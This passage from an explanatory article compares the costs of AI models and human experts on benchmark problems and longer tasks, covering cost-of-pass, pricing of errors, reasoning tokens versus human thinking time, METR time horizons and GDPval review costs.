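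The second row assumes that the three winning teams shared prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and that the other 25 or so participants each received the $150 honorarium. If every member of a winning team got the full prize, the cost would be about $420. Neither figure is a market price, because the honorarium came to only $33 an hour and the organisers also offered recognition and the chance to contribute to research. Rein also found when recruiting for GPQA that money alone doesn't attract people with the deepest expertise, because they usually have good jobs already.

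The contest may also understate what well-chosen experts could do. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, and survey respondents spent an average of about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem. Epoch AI estimates the human score on the contest problems at 20% to 30%, between the average team's score and the pooled result.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved five of the 23 problems (22%), taking about 5 to 20 minutes on each. If it wrote tokens as fast as it did in Vals AI's AIME test, an attempt cost between 14 and 57 cents, and a correct answer between 65 cents and $2.62. By that rough estimate, a correct answer from a team cost at least 65 times as much, even at the contest's low pay. Epoch AI predicted at the time that models would clearly surpass its human baseline by the end of 2025. Models have since improved a great deal, and GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September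 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

### The choice of wage

A tutor's hourly rate is a questionable estimate of the price of solving problems, because it also covers explaining the solutions and, usually, preparing and finding students. A company with a steady supply of problems could probably hire someone to solve them for less.

Location matters even more. When Erol and colleagues replaced US rates with Indian ones, the top price of an AIME problem fell from $20 to $4.55, and that of a GPQA question from $58 to $29. The AIME frontier with o3-mini fell from $2.03 to $0.49, although the model, its answers and its token costs were the same. The calculation above reproduces the new figure. Three unsolved problems at $4.55 add 45.5 cents to the average, and the other 27 add about 3 cents.

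The wage can also change which model looks best. At US rates, o1 had a slightly lower GPQA frontier than o3-mini ($8.07 against $8.18), but at Indian rates o3-mini's was lower ($4.13 against $4.24). Lower expert wages make a model's failures less expensive, so o1's few additional correct answers no longer made up for its higher token costs.

### The random guesser

A GPQA question has four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A correct answer therefore takes four guesses on average, and if each guess costs almost nothing, the cost-of-pass is tiny. Erol and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B pick random answers. Its cost per correct answer on GPQA Diamond was $0.00021, about 38,000 times lower than the $8.07 frontier with o1.

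The published figure evidently uses the known one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. If the guesser had been scored on eight attempts at each question, like the other models, it would have failed all eight on about 10% of the questions. The expert's fees for those questions would have raised its frontier to nearly $6, which would still have beaten o1.

The guesser does better because a wrong answer costs only its tokens. A model that reasons to the same wrong answer every time has a success rate of zero on that question and incurs the full $58, while the guesser will eventually be right. But the guesser's correct answers are only useful to a buyer who can tell which ones they are, and that buyer wouldn't need the guesser.

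The same problem affects questions that aren't multiple choice. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. At the GPQA guesser's cost per attempt, a correct AIME answer would cost about 5 cents, far less than the $20 charged for each problem o3-mini didn't solve.

*Cost-of-Pass* proposes four fixes: leaving guessers out of the comparison, asking each question several times with the options shuffled and requiring a consistent answer, giving credit only for several successes in a row, and charging for failed attempts. Excluding guessers is easy when someone has labelled them, but a real model may guess on some questions and reason on others.

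Requiring a streak of correct answers helps only if the streak is long. A guesser gets three GPQA answers in a row right once in 64 tries, so a streak of three would still cost only about a cent. A streak of eight would raise the guesser's cost to about $28, the first point at which it exceeds o1's $8.07. But requiring eight in a row would also make models that don't guess look much worse.

The comparison works better if it includes the cost of checking answers. If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs five minutes to check an answer, each attempt costs an additional $8.33. A correct answer then costs $33 from the guesser and about $12 from o3-mini, which got 72% of GPQA right.

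### Putting a price on mistakes

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, drop the idea of retrying until an answer is right. They ask what a single answer costs once its consequences are included:

$$\text{total cost} = C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E E + \lambda_A A$$

$C$ is the cost of the tokens and $L$ is the waiting time. $E$ is 1 if the answer is wrong, and $A$ is 1 if the system declines to answer, for instance to pass the question to a human expert. Each $\lambda$ is a price set by the user. The price of error, $\lambda_E$, is what the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer.

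Ignoring waiting time, a more accurate option is worth its higher cost if the price of error exceeds the extra cost divided by the reduction in the error rate. For GPQA Diamond, the figures above give these thresholds:

| Choice | Extra cost per question | Fewer errors per 100 | Worth it if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini instead of a random guesser | 1 cent | 47 | 2 cents |
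| o1 instead of o3-mini | 24 cents | 2 | $11 |
| A perfect expert at $58 instead of o3-mini | $58 | 28 | $205 |
| A perfect expert at $58 instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | $58 | 5 | $1,270 |

Guessing stops being the cheapest option once a mistake costs more than 2 cents. The last two rows hold only for an expert who is always right. OpenAI's PhDs scored slightly lower than o3-mini, so by these numbers it would not be worth hiring one of them instead, however much a mistake cost.

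On 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models had much lower error rates than other models but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. Reasoning models were the better choice when an error cost more than 1 cent, according to the paper's abstract, or 20 cents, according to its results section. Even 20 cents is a small amount, equal to the cost of having a worker spend five minutes redoing the task at a wage of $2.40 an hour.

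They also object to cost-of-pass's assumption that failures are due to chance. This is a strong objection to dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average score, but *Cost-of-Pass* estimates success separately for each problem, which is why o3-mini's AIME figure was $2.03 instead of 2.6 cents. In effect, the frontier also includes a price of error, the expert's fee, which applies only to problems the model never solves.

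The price of error can be as hard to estimate as an expert's fee. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They estimate that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that one in 100 is wrong:

$$\$500{,}000 \times \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}}{\tfrac{1}{100}} \approx \$333$$

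On these assumptions, only one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the $333 is the legal cost to the doctor or hospital and leaves out nearly all the harm to patients. If the models' error rates were the same as on GPQA, a perfect expert charging $58 would be worth hiring at that price instead of o3-mini but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding $1,000 per error for harm to the patient would make the expert worth hiring instead of either model.

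## Reasoning tokens and human thinking time

The comparisons so far convert both human minutes and tokens into money. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and other neuroscientists at MIT compared minutes with tokens directly. They gave people and AI models the same problems and found that the problems that take people longer also take models more reasoning tokens. The result concerns the relative effort that different problems take, so it doesn't provide a way to convert tokens into seconds.

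### Seven tasks, timed and counted

An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning. The version that appeared in the journal PNAS in November 2025 has seven tasks. Two papers that reused its materials, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, give these numbers:

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
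| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60, for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning (if A is above B and B above C, where is A?) | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgments about short stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles | 400 | crowd workers from H-ARC |

The human figure for each problem is the average response time of the people who tried it. Only about ten people tried each arithmetic or intuitive problem, so those averages are fairly noisy. The model's figure is the number of tokens in its reasoning before the answer. De Varda didn't time the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

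Within a task, the correlation between human time and R1's token count averaged 0.57. Between tasks, the correlation between average time and average token count was 0.97. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about a third for 0.57 and 94% for 0.97.

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven data points. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most, for both people and models, and two such extremes can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Hu and Wang left out ARC, used different models, and found a correlation of about 0.89.

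The average of 0.57 also combines very different results across tasks, including 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. For the ARC puzzles, Wang reports rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. Rank correlations compare only the order of the problems.

### What a correlation leaves out

These invented figures show a person and four models on the same four problems. The correlations use the logarithms of the times and token counts, as the follow-up studies do.

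| Invented figures | Person | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 s | 200 tokens | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Problem 2 | 20 s | 500 | 50,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Problem 3 | 40 s | 600 | 60,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Problem 4 | 80 s | 2,000 | 200,000 | 6,400 | 500 |
| Total | 150 s | 3,300 | 330,000 | 8,500 | 3,300 |
| Correlation with the person | | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

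If Model B used exactly 100 times as many tokens as Model A on every problem, both models' token counts would have the same correlation with a person's thinking time. A study like de Varda's would therefore rate the two as equally human-like, even though B would cost 100 times as much at the same price per token.

Model C's token counts correlate perfectly with the person's times, but it uses 10 tokens for each second the person spends on problem 1 and 80 for each second on problem 4. Even a perfect correlation of this kind therefore wouldn't provide a fixed rate for converting human thinking time into tokens.

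Model D uses as many tokens in total as Model A but distributes them differently, with fewer on the hardest problem than on the two before it. The correlation between its token counts and human thinking time is close to the study's within-task average, so a correlation of that size can occur even with large mismatches on individual problems.

### Long questions and hard questions

People take longer to read a long question, and a model may write more about one because it contains more details. Question length could therefore produce a correlation between human thinking time and reasoning tokens even if the longer questions were no harder for people or the model.

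*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for this. In the study, 120 people chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story. About 30 people answered each of the 160 items. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose this task because an item's form does not reveal how hard it is, whereas a model could learn that certain types of syllogism call for long answers.

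Item length had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so it alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. This is unsurprising, because the average item had 33.5 words, which take about eight seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and people spent less than 14 seconds on each item, including its share of the time spent on instructions.

After the correction, every model's token count still correlated with the human times. The correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. So length doesn't explain all of the correlation, at least in this task. But the best model's token count accounted for only 35% of the variation that a perfect predictor could have explained, given the noise in the human times.

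DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained to reason, reached 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. Arthur takes the reasoning models' higher figures as a sign that their traces capture something extra. That evidence is thin because the difference between V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, could easily be due to chance.

Arthur also showed that some of the mismatch comes from measuring a model only once. The main tests used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token, and this sometimes caused long loops. When Arthur let the output of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, vary and averaged 25 runs, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging makes the comparison fairer because the human figures are also averages.

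Hu and Wang's correlations range from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and the model. They didn't correct for length, which may explain much of the strength of some of the higher correlations.

### Whether the extra tokens do any work

The most direct challenge to the study was an experiment by Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They argued that if tokens measure effort as time does in people, changing the amount of reasoning should change how well the model performs. They ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on six of the seven tasks, with settings from no reasoning to high effort. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit sums.

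One proposed explanation is that the models' training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions. A model could then have learned to write long answers to problems that look hard, without doing any more of the computation that helps solve them.

De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and get longer with the same problem features that slow people down. Hu and Wang ran a similar test on two GPT-OSS models. They compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect: addition or subtraction, with or without carrying, two or three numbers, one or two digits. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder problems used more tokens. In the larger model, as in people, carrying made a clear difference when the problem was written in numerals but not when it was written in words.

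The result of 47 out of 48 overstates the evidence, though. The figure includes each of 16 comparisons three times, once at each effort setting, and the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. A comparison also counts as a success however small the difference, so the result is compatible with Vankov and colleagues' observation that one-digit and two-digit sums used similar numbers of tokens.

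More reasoning might also fail to raise accuracy for a simpler reason: many of these problems are too easy. Wang dropped arithmetic from a reanalysis of the data because the reasoning models got almost all the problems right, and each model made only five to eight errors on the relational problems. In Arthur's task, high effort made little difference to GPT-OSS-20B's overall accuracy but raised its accuracy on the hardest third of the items from 54% to 69%.

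Vankov and colleagues also found that removing reasoning mostly did not reduce accuracy. Ceiling effects may explain why adding reasoning didn't help, but they can't explain this result. The number of tokens a model uses by default on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to how many it needs. This matters when comparing efficiency, because a user could sometimes get the same accuracy with far fewer tokens.

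### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on a model's effort setting. They ran both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks other than ARC. The average correlation within tasks was just over 0.5 at every setting, and between tasks it was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. They conclude that the models learn in training how to divide their reasoning between problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

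Those near-identical numbers make the experiment look stronger than it is. In most cases, the setting changed the token counts only modestly, so it could do little to change how they correlated with anything else. Hu and Wang acknowledge this when they describe the check, but then treat the small change as a finding about how the models work. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. It favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by odds of about 2.4 to 1, and they count only odds above 3 to 1 as moderate evidence.

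Arthur's effort test gave a similar result, with length-corrected correlations of 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, a difference well within chance. But both results come from the GPT-OSS family, and the effort setting has a much larger effect in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that GPT-5's estimated cost on one decision task rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort and about 100-fold from minimal to medium. It is unknown whether GPT-5's match with human times would persist after a change that large.

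### Whether the written reasoning reflects the computation

The other two letters to PNAS question what the tokens represent. Yueqing Hu, who later co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, suggested that a model's written reasoning may be "performative scaffolding". On this view, the text influences what the model writes next but doesn't faithfully record how the model reaches its answer. Counting tokens would then measure the length of the text rather than how demanding the thinking was.

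There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't fully reflect its computation. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models about as much as written reasoning on some tasks, and others in which models reasoned without writing any words. De Varda largely agrees. He told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form.

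The reply to Hu is that the traces don't need to be faithful for their length to track the effort of thinking, and that people's accounts of their own reasoning aren't fully reliable either. This seems right, since someone who mutters nonsense while working will still mutter for longer over a harder problem. But length is then only an indirect sign of effort, and it could stop being one if a developer trained the model to write shorter traces.

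Marin Dujmović objects that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. His example is that a bird and a car both presumably take longer over longer journeys, yet they move by different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a pattern that needs explaining. They place the similarity at the "rational" level, meaning how much effort a problem calls for, rather than in the steps that solve it, so the two sides hardly disagree about the mechanism.

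They may still disagree about how surprising the pattern is. If harder problems require more work from any competent solver, some correlation between reasoning tokens and human thinking time is almost inevitable.

An experiment on distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating a larger one's answers, suggests that reasoning length doesn't inevitably track human thinking time. Hu and Wang cite earlier work by Hu and other colleagues, which found that the average correlation between the two was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for their imitators, though the imitators still wrote long reasoning. This counts somewhat against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because the imitators learned from worked solutions of varying length, as that explanation describes, yet matched people less well. The evidence isn't decisive, because the imitators may simply have been weaker models.

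### Attempts that fail

Wang separated successful from failed attempts in the original data and found opposite patterns for people and reasoning models on the ARC puzzles, which an average over all attempts can conceal. When people tried the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

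Some people apparently gave up early. The fastest quarter of wrong human answers had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. A person who gives up lowers the average time spent on a hard puzzle, whereas a model that is making no progress tends to keep writing. Wang found that wrong ARC traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than right ones of the same length.

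The difference is less clear on other types of problem. The intuitive problems show a similar pattern, but on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, not between successful and failed runs of one model.

The ARC result has another problem. In Wang's counts, the four models with the most scored answers got only 5% to 20% of the puzzles right, while H-ARC's workers solved nearly half on the first try. The match on ARC is therefore largely between how long people spend on a puzzle and how much a model writes while failing to solve it. Current models solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and may distribute their tokens differently.

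When users pay by the token, long failed attempts cost the most. Stopping a model once its reasoning gets too long might save money with little loss of accuracy, or it might cut off attempts that were about to succeed. Wang proposes testing this by running the same model on the same problem many times with randomly chosen token limits and recording how often it gets the answer right.

### Why there is no exchange rate

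No rate for converting tokens into minutes of human thought is in general use, and there are several reasons to doubt that a useful one could exist.

A model has no fixed token count for a given problem. The count depends on the effort setting, and small changes in wording or presentation can also affect it. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when one option was marked as the default as when none was. Even with the same settings and wording, GPT-OSS-20B's token counts varied enough that Arthur needed 19 runs to get a stable correlation.

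Tokens don't convert into the model's own running time either, let alone a person's, because a model can work on many samples at once, as o3-preview probably did. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) gives an example from a set of theorem-proving problems. Instead of one long attempt at each problem, the model made several short ones in parallel without the usual reasoning, and a program checked the proofs. Accuracy was slightly higher, total tokens fell 3.9-fold, and the delay fell 6.5-fold. A tokens-per-second rate measured on the long attempts would therefore overestimate the delay for the short ones by a factor of about 1.7.

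Speed also depends on the provider. The same 6,000-token answer takes two minutes at 50 tokens per second and half a minute at 200. This is why de Varda counted tokens, but it also means that the count doesn't measure how long anyone waited.

Tokens are also not a standard unit, as the two Claude models' counts showed, and the studies here count each model's tokens with its own tokeniser. This doesn't undermine a correlation within one model, but it would change the ratio of tokens to human thinking time from model to model, as would differences in computation per token. Token counts also exclude any reasoning a model does internally without writing it down.

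Human response time is also an imprecise measure of thinking, because it covers everything from reading the question to entering the answer. In Arthur's task, reading probably took up more than half of that time. On ARC, the time also includes drawing the answer. When Wang accounted for the number of grid changes, the link between longer human attempts and success shrank by about half, so some of what looks like longer thinking is time spent editing the grid. A model's reasoning token count leaves out the equivalent steps, since the question is input and the final answer comes after the reasoning.

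The two Google models that solved the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle used 96 and 138,000 reasoning tokens, and published averages for human time on such puzzles range from 30 seconds to nearly six minutes. Depending on the figures used, one second of human time would equal anything from about a quarter of a token to 4,600 tokens.

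## Longer tasks: the cost of AI agents against wages

For tasks that take people hours or days, researchers mostly time people doing them instead of converting tokens into human time. They then test whether an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, can complete the same task and at what cost. When an agent succeeds, its computing bill is usually a small fraction of a person's pay, but the gap narrows a great deal once someone has to check the work and redo the failed tasks.

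### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR measure an agent's ability by its time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

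To find the horizon, METR runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter for the models in the 2025 paper. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

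The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to 30 hours. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On most of the longer tasks, METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

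Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If METR measured the participants the way it measures models, their time horizon would be about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure too low, partly because the pay encouraged people to give up early and move on, much as it did in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions.

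The contractors' lack of background knowledge, by contrast, makes tasks take longer. On real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

A tenfold increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

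In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's figures were about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR also reported in April 2026 that agents in a separate coding test called MirrorCode could complete some tasks that take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program.

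### An agent's bill and an engineer's pay

Kwa and colleagues value human time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. At that rate, more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as a person would have. A two-hour task costs $287 in human time, so a typical successful run on it would cost less than $29.

That figure leaves out failed runs. If failures are due to chance, an agent at its 50% horizon needs two attempts per success on average. Two attempts at $29 would still cost only a fifth of the human price. But chance explains only some failures. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when the agent's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

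The result also depends heavily on which person the agent replaces. One bug in METR's repository took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both fixed it properly. At $143.61 an hour, that is $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor. An agent that cost a tenth as much as the contractor would cost $19, more than the maintainer. Reviewing the agent's fix would add about $8, based on the 3.5 minutes maintainers spent on average reviewing a submission.

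### Ord's hourly cost

Agents have become able to do longer tasks partly because developers run larger models for longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost is rising even faster than the length of the tasks. He divides the cost of running an agent by the human time for the task:

$$\text{hourly cost} = \frac{\text{cost of the agent's run}}{\text{human time for the task}}$$

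If an agent costs $30 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $15, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If the cost and the task length both triple, the hourly cost stays the same.

Ord took his numbers from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent on a task. At first, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon, so the hourly cost falls until it reaches its minimum at what Ord calls the sweet spot. After that, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon, and the curve eventually becomes nearly flat. Ord places the saturation point where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

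| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its final plateau starts |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

The chart's human engineers cost $120 an hour at best. Raising GPT-5's budget from about $10 to $240 per task extended its horizon from 45 minutes to two hours. It therefore cost about a ninth as much as a person on 45-minute tasks and was no cheaper on two-hour tasks. The added time cost about $184 an hour, which is above the human rate, although GPT-5's average cost per hour did not exceed that rate.

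Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and are already close to human costs for some models. He concludes that growing spending explains part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall further behind it.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Ord had data on only a handful of models, and he plotted their hourly costs against their time horizons, not their release dates. The most expensive models were OpenAI's, and METR had estimated their prices from those of the older o1. Ord suspects that their true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much as the chart implies, its highest hourly cost would drop from $350 to $117, just below the human rate.

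### Budgets and actual spending

Another problem is that the chart shows a spending limit, which can be much higher than the cost of a successful run. A run that doesn't finish within the limit counts as a failure. The full horizon also depends on successes at tasks longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough for those too.

Suppose an agent solves 94% of half-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is two hours. Suppose also that each successful run costs $5 for every hour the task would take a person. A successful run on an eight-hour task then costs $40, and any spending limit below that would turn it into a failure and shorten the measured horizon. Ord's method would divide $40 by two hours and get $20 an hour, four times the actual hourly rate for successful runs.

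Failed runs complicate this objection. If each one uses up the whole $40, solving a two-hour task takes, on average, one failure at $40 and one success at $10, or $25 per hour of human time. Ord's $20 would then be slightly too low. But the hourly cost also depends on how well the buyer can tell when to stop a run. A buyer who knew roughly how long the task was could stop each run at $10, bringing the cost down to $10 an hour.

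Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, gives a reason to expect early stopping to work. In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), a set of short notes, he observes that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, a low spending limit loses few successes. GPT-6 Astra is an exception on ARC-AGI-3, where it solved every game at several times the human cost.

Where the newest capability is too expensive, it may not stay so for long, given how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on ARC-AGI-1 fell. Ord also expects costs to fall, but a forecast based only on METR's trend would leave out the delay before they do.

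### Checking, retrying and repairing

An agent's bill omits the cost of the work that people do after it finishes. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, estimated this cost using a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing slides, spreadsheets and legal or medical documents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compared the models' results with a professional's, without being told which was which.

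The cost analysis covers 220 tasks. Professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, which cost $361 at the median wage for their occupation. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 cost 474 times less than the professional, which implies an average of about 76 cents per task.

Suppose a professional has the model try the task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

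$$C_{\text{try}} = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's bill, $R$ the cost of the review, $H$ the cost of human work and $w$ the chance that the result is good enough. OpenAI used the model's win rate for $w$, which is how often experts preferred its work to the professional's. GPT-5 won 39% of the time:

- the model's bill: $0.76
- the review: $86
- doing the task after a failure: 0.61 × $361 = $220
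- total: about $307

Using GPT-5 saves $54 per task, or 15%, although the model alone is 474 times cheaper than the professional. Results for three of the models show how little the bill matters:

| Model | Win rate | Human cost ÷ model's bill | Human cost ÷ cost with one try | Human cost ÷ cost with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
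| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but using it would have raised the total cost, because the professional would usually have reviewed its work and then done the task anyway. Even a free model saves money only if it succeeds more than 24% of the time, because reviewing the work costs 24% as much as doing the task. If the review still took 109 minutes, a free model that always succeeded would cut the total cost by a factor of 4.2.

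These figures also suggest that paying for more reasoning is often worthwhile. Each percentage point of extra success saves $3.61 of human work, nearly five times GPT-5's total cost. A model that cost ten times as much and succeeded 80% of the time would lower the expected cost from $307 to $166. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably save more.

The last column of the table assumes that the professional keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. With $n$ attempts before the professional takes over, the expected cost is

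$$C_n = (M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

For GPT-5, the cost falls to $274 with two attempts and to about $222 with unlimited attempts. But this formula, too, assumes that failures are due to chance. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the others, a second attempt would only add another review, and the cost would be $360, almost exactly the cost of the professional working alone. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, so the true cost is somewhere between the estimates from these two assumptions. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula is also biased in the opposite direction, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

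Using the win rate for $w$ is also strict, because a result can be usable without being better than a professional's. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing results, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If a person redid only the bad or catastrophic results, they would redo at most 18% of tasks, and the expected cost would fall to about $151. Repairing a flawed result could be cheaper still, since the formula assumes the person starts again.

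The wage matters much less here than for single exam questions. The median wages OpenAI used average about $54 an hour, which probably understates the pay of such experienced people. But doubling the wage would double the cost of both the review and the human work, so GPT-5 would still save about 15%.

Reviewing a result costs over a hundred times as much as producing one, but reviewing every result can still be worthwhile because of the worst mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results, or at most 1.8% of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Counting only those mistakes, reviewing everything pays for itself if each one would cost more than about $5,000. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the cost of such mistakes and assumes that the professional's own work needs no review.

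### The budget at which people become cheaper

GDPval gives each task one price, but in research and engineering a buyer can always spend more to get a better result. METR (2026) compares people and agents on such work by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved, METR concluded that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up on retesting. The other four had expenditure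 horizons between $600 and $3,300.

These numbers depend strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Expenditure horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes the result 120-fold. METR thinks its $2,500 figure is probably too low, and the interviews support this. The two contributors reported an average of 24 hours for each of six improvements. One of them also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or another 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records.

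METR counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the total for most runs, but left out the contributors' computing costs. The omission probably matters little, since each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. Their costs were low because they mostly experimented on a single chip. The agents had 32 chips available at all times, which METR thinks they used inefficiently.

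### TasteVal: equal compute for people and models

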